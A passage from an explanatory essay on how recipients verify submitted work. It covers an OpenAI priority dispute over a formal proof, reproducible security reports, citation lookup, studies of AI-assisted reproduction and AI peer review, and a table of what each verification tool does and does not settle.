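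OpenAI denied that its employees or agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian magazine quotes a narrower assurance that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not possibly have influenced the system. The two statements are compatible if the anonymised data could include older prompts. Buckmaster accused nobody of copying and called for an independent investigation.

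A shared source might explain part of the resemblance. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Buckmaster replies that almost nobody else he knew of was working on it. In a second dispute, over authorship, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had pressed for Alpöge's removal from a paper. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies this but apologises for a remark about a rival's career.

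The Lean code would be the same whether OpenAI's agents found the idea themselves, followed a rumour or benefited from someone's drafts. To investigate, an outsider would need OpenAI's training data, its access logs and the 2.7 million messages that the agents exchanged. OpenAI could sign those records, but the signature would show only that nobody had changed them since. A court or investigator would still have to establish that they were complete.

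Researchers can partly protect their claim to an idea by publishing the digital fingerprint of a draft. They can later reveal the draft to prove that they had it on that date, though this wouldn't prove that somebody else took the idea. Credit matters beyond one prize because personal reputation consists of credit for past work. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour is enough to bring thousands of agents to the same problem.

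### Work that computers can only partly check

Most submissions to journals, courts and software projects are not formal proofs, and a computer can usually check only part of them. A security report with a reproducible test case is among the easier ones to check. A maintainer can run the test and see the program fail, which is how curl's maintainers confirmed, within hours, a serious flaw that Anthropic reported. Running a stranger's code is risky, so it is best done on an isolated system. The test also shows only that the program fails. Whether the failure is a security problem depends on how people use the program, and curl's maintainers judged most of OSS Scanner's 45 reports to be ordinary bugs.

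Software can look up a citation in seconds and catch most invented ones. If it has the full text of the source, it can also search for quotations, which would catch the invented ones that American courts increasingly see. But someone still has to judge whether the source supports the claim, and many of the sources in KPMG's report did not support the claims they were cited for.

For a statistical study, a recipient can rerun the original code on the original data. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and AI do this. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave them published social science studies. Teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, and AI-assisted teams 91%. AI-led teams, in which researchers guided the AI as little as possible, did so about 37% of the time. Teams without AI also found more major errors, on average 0.7 more than AI-assisted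 teams and 1.1 more than AI-led ones.

The experiments used the versions of ChatGPT available in 2024, so the 37% figure is probably a poor guide to current agents, which can work on software for hours without help. Reproduction still can't detect invented data or a survey question that measured something other than what the paper claims, because the code will produce the published numbers in both cases.

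Judging those things takes a reviewer, and AI reviewers have become good at parts of the job. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in late 2025. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

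GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, important and well supported 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of their points were ones no human had raised. The comparison may favour the AI a little, since each model could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged almost nine. Human reviewers might also have scored higher if they had been limited to their best five.

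Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect points came from not knowing the customs of specialised fields, losing track of long papers with many files, or exaggerating minor problems. The criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. By Goldman's argument about dependent experts, a second AI's approval therefore adds less evidence than a second person's. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist human reviewers rather than replace them, though stronger models have appeared since.

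A more basic limit is that every paper in the study eventually passed review at a leading journal. The results show that AI can find worthwhile faults in good papers, but not how often it would catch a paper whose central claim was false. Editors most need to know that before relying on AI instead of a reviewer or a reputation. An AI review is also an opinion that someone else must evaluate, whereas a failed test or a rejected proof settles a definite point. Authors with the same AI can also revise a paper until the AI raises no objections, as they can with any screening tool.

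### Where a name still matters

Each tool removes a different part of the recipient's problem.

| Tool | What the recipient no longer has to guess | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Signature or identity check | Whether the named sender really sent it | Whether the sender checked it |
| Watermark or AI label | Sometimes, whether AI helped to write it | Whether it is any good |
| Formal proof | Whether the reasoning is valid | Whether the formal statement matches the claim |
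| Reproducible test case | Whether the failure happens | How much it matters |
| Citation lookup | Whether the source exists | Whether it supports the claim |
| Rerunning code | Whether the data produce the published numbers | Whether the data are genuine and relevant |

Tools that test the work itself also let a busy recipient rely less on names. In the earlier maintainer example, a check that cost 6 was worth doing only for senders whose work had a 60–70% chance of being sound. If an automatic test can determine whether the work is sound at a cost of 0.5, that range widens to 5–97.5%. The maintainer then tests fixes from both the newcomer at 40% and the known programmer at 80%, and the result counts for more than either one's record.

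Machine-checkable evidence helps only if the test covers what matters. A software fix can pass every automatic test and still make the program harder to maintain, so someone has to read it, and reviewers' time is as scarce as before. A legal brief that applies an old precedent to new facts, or a paper that reinterprets a historical event, may contain nothing a computer can test except the references, so an unknown author with a sound argument still needs someone to spend an hour reading it.
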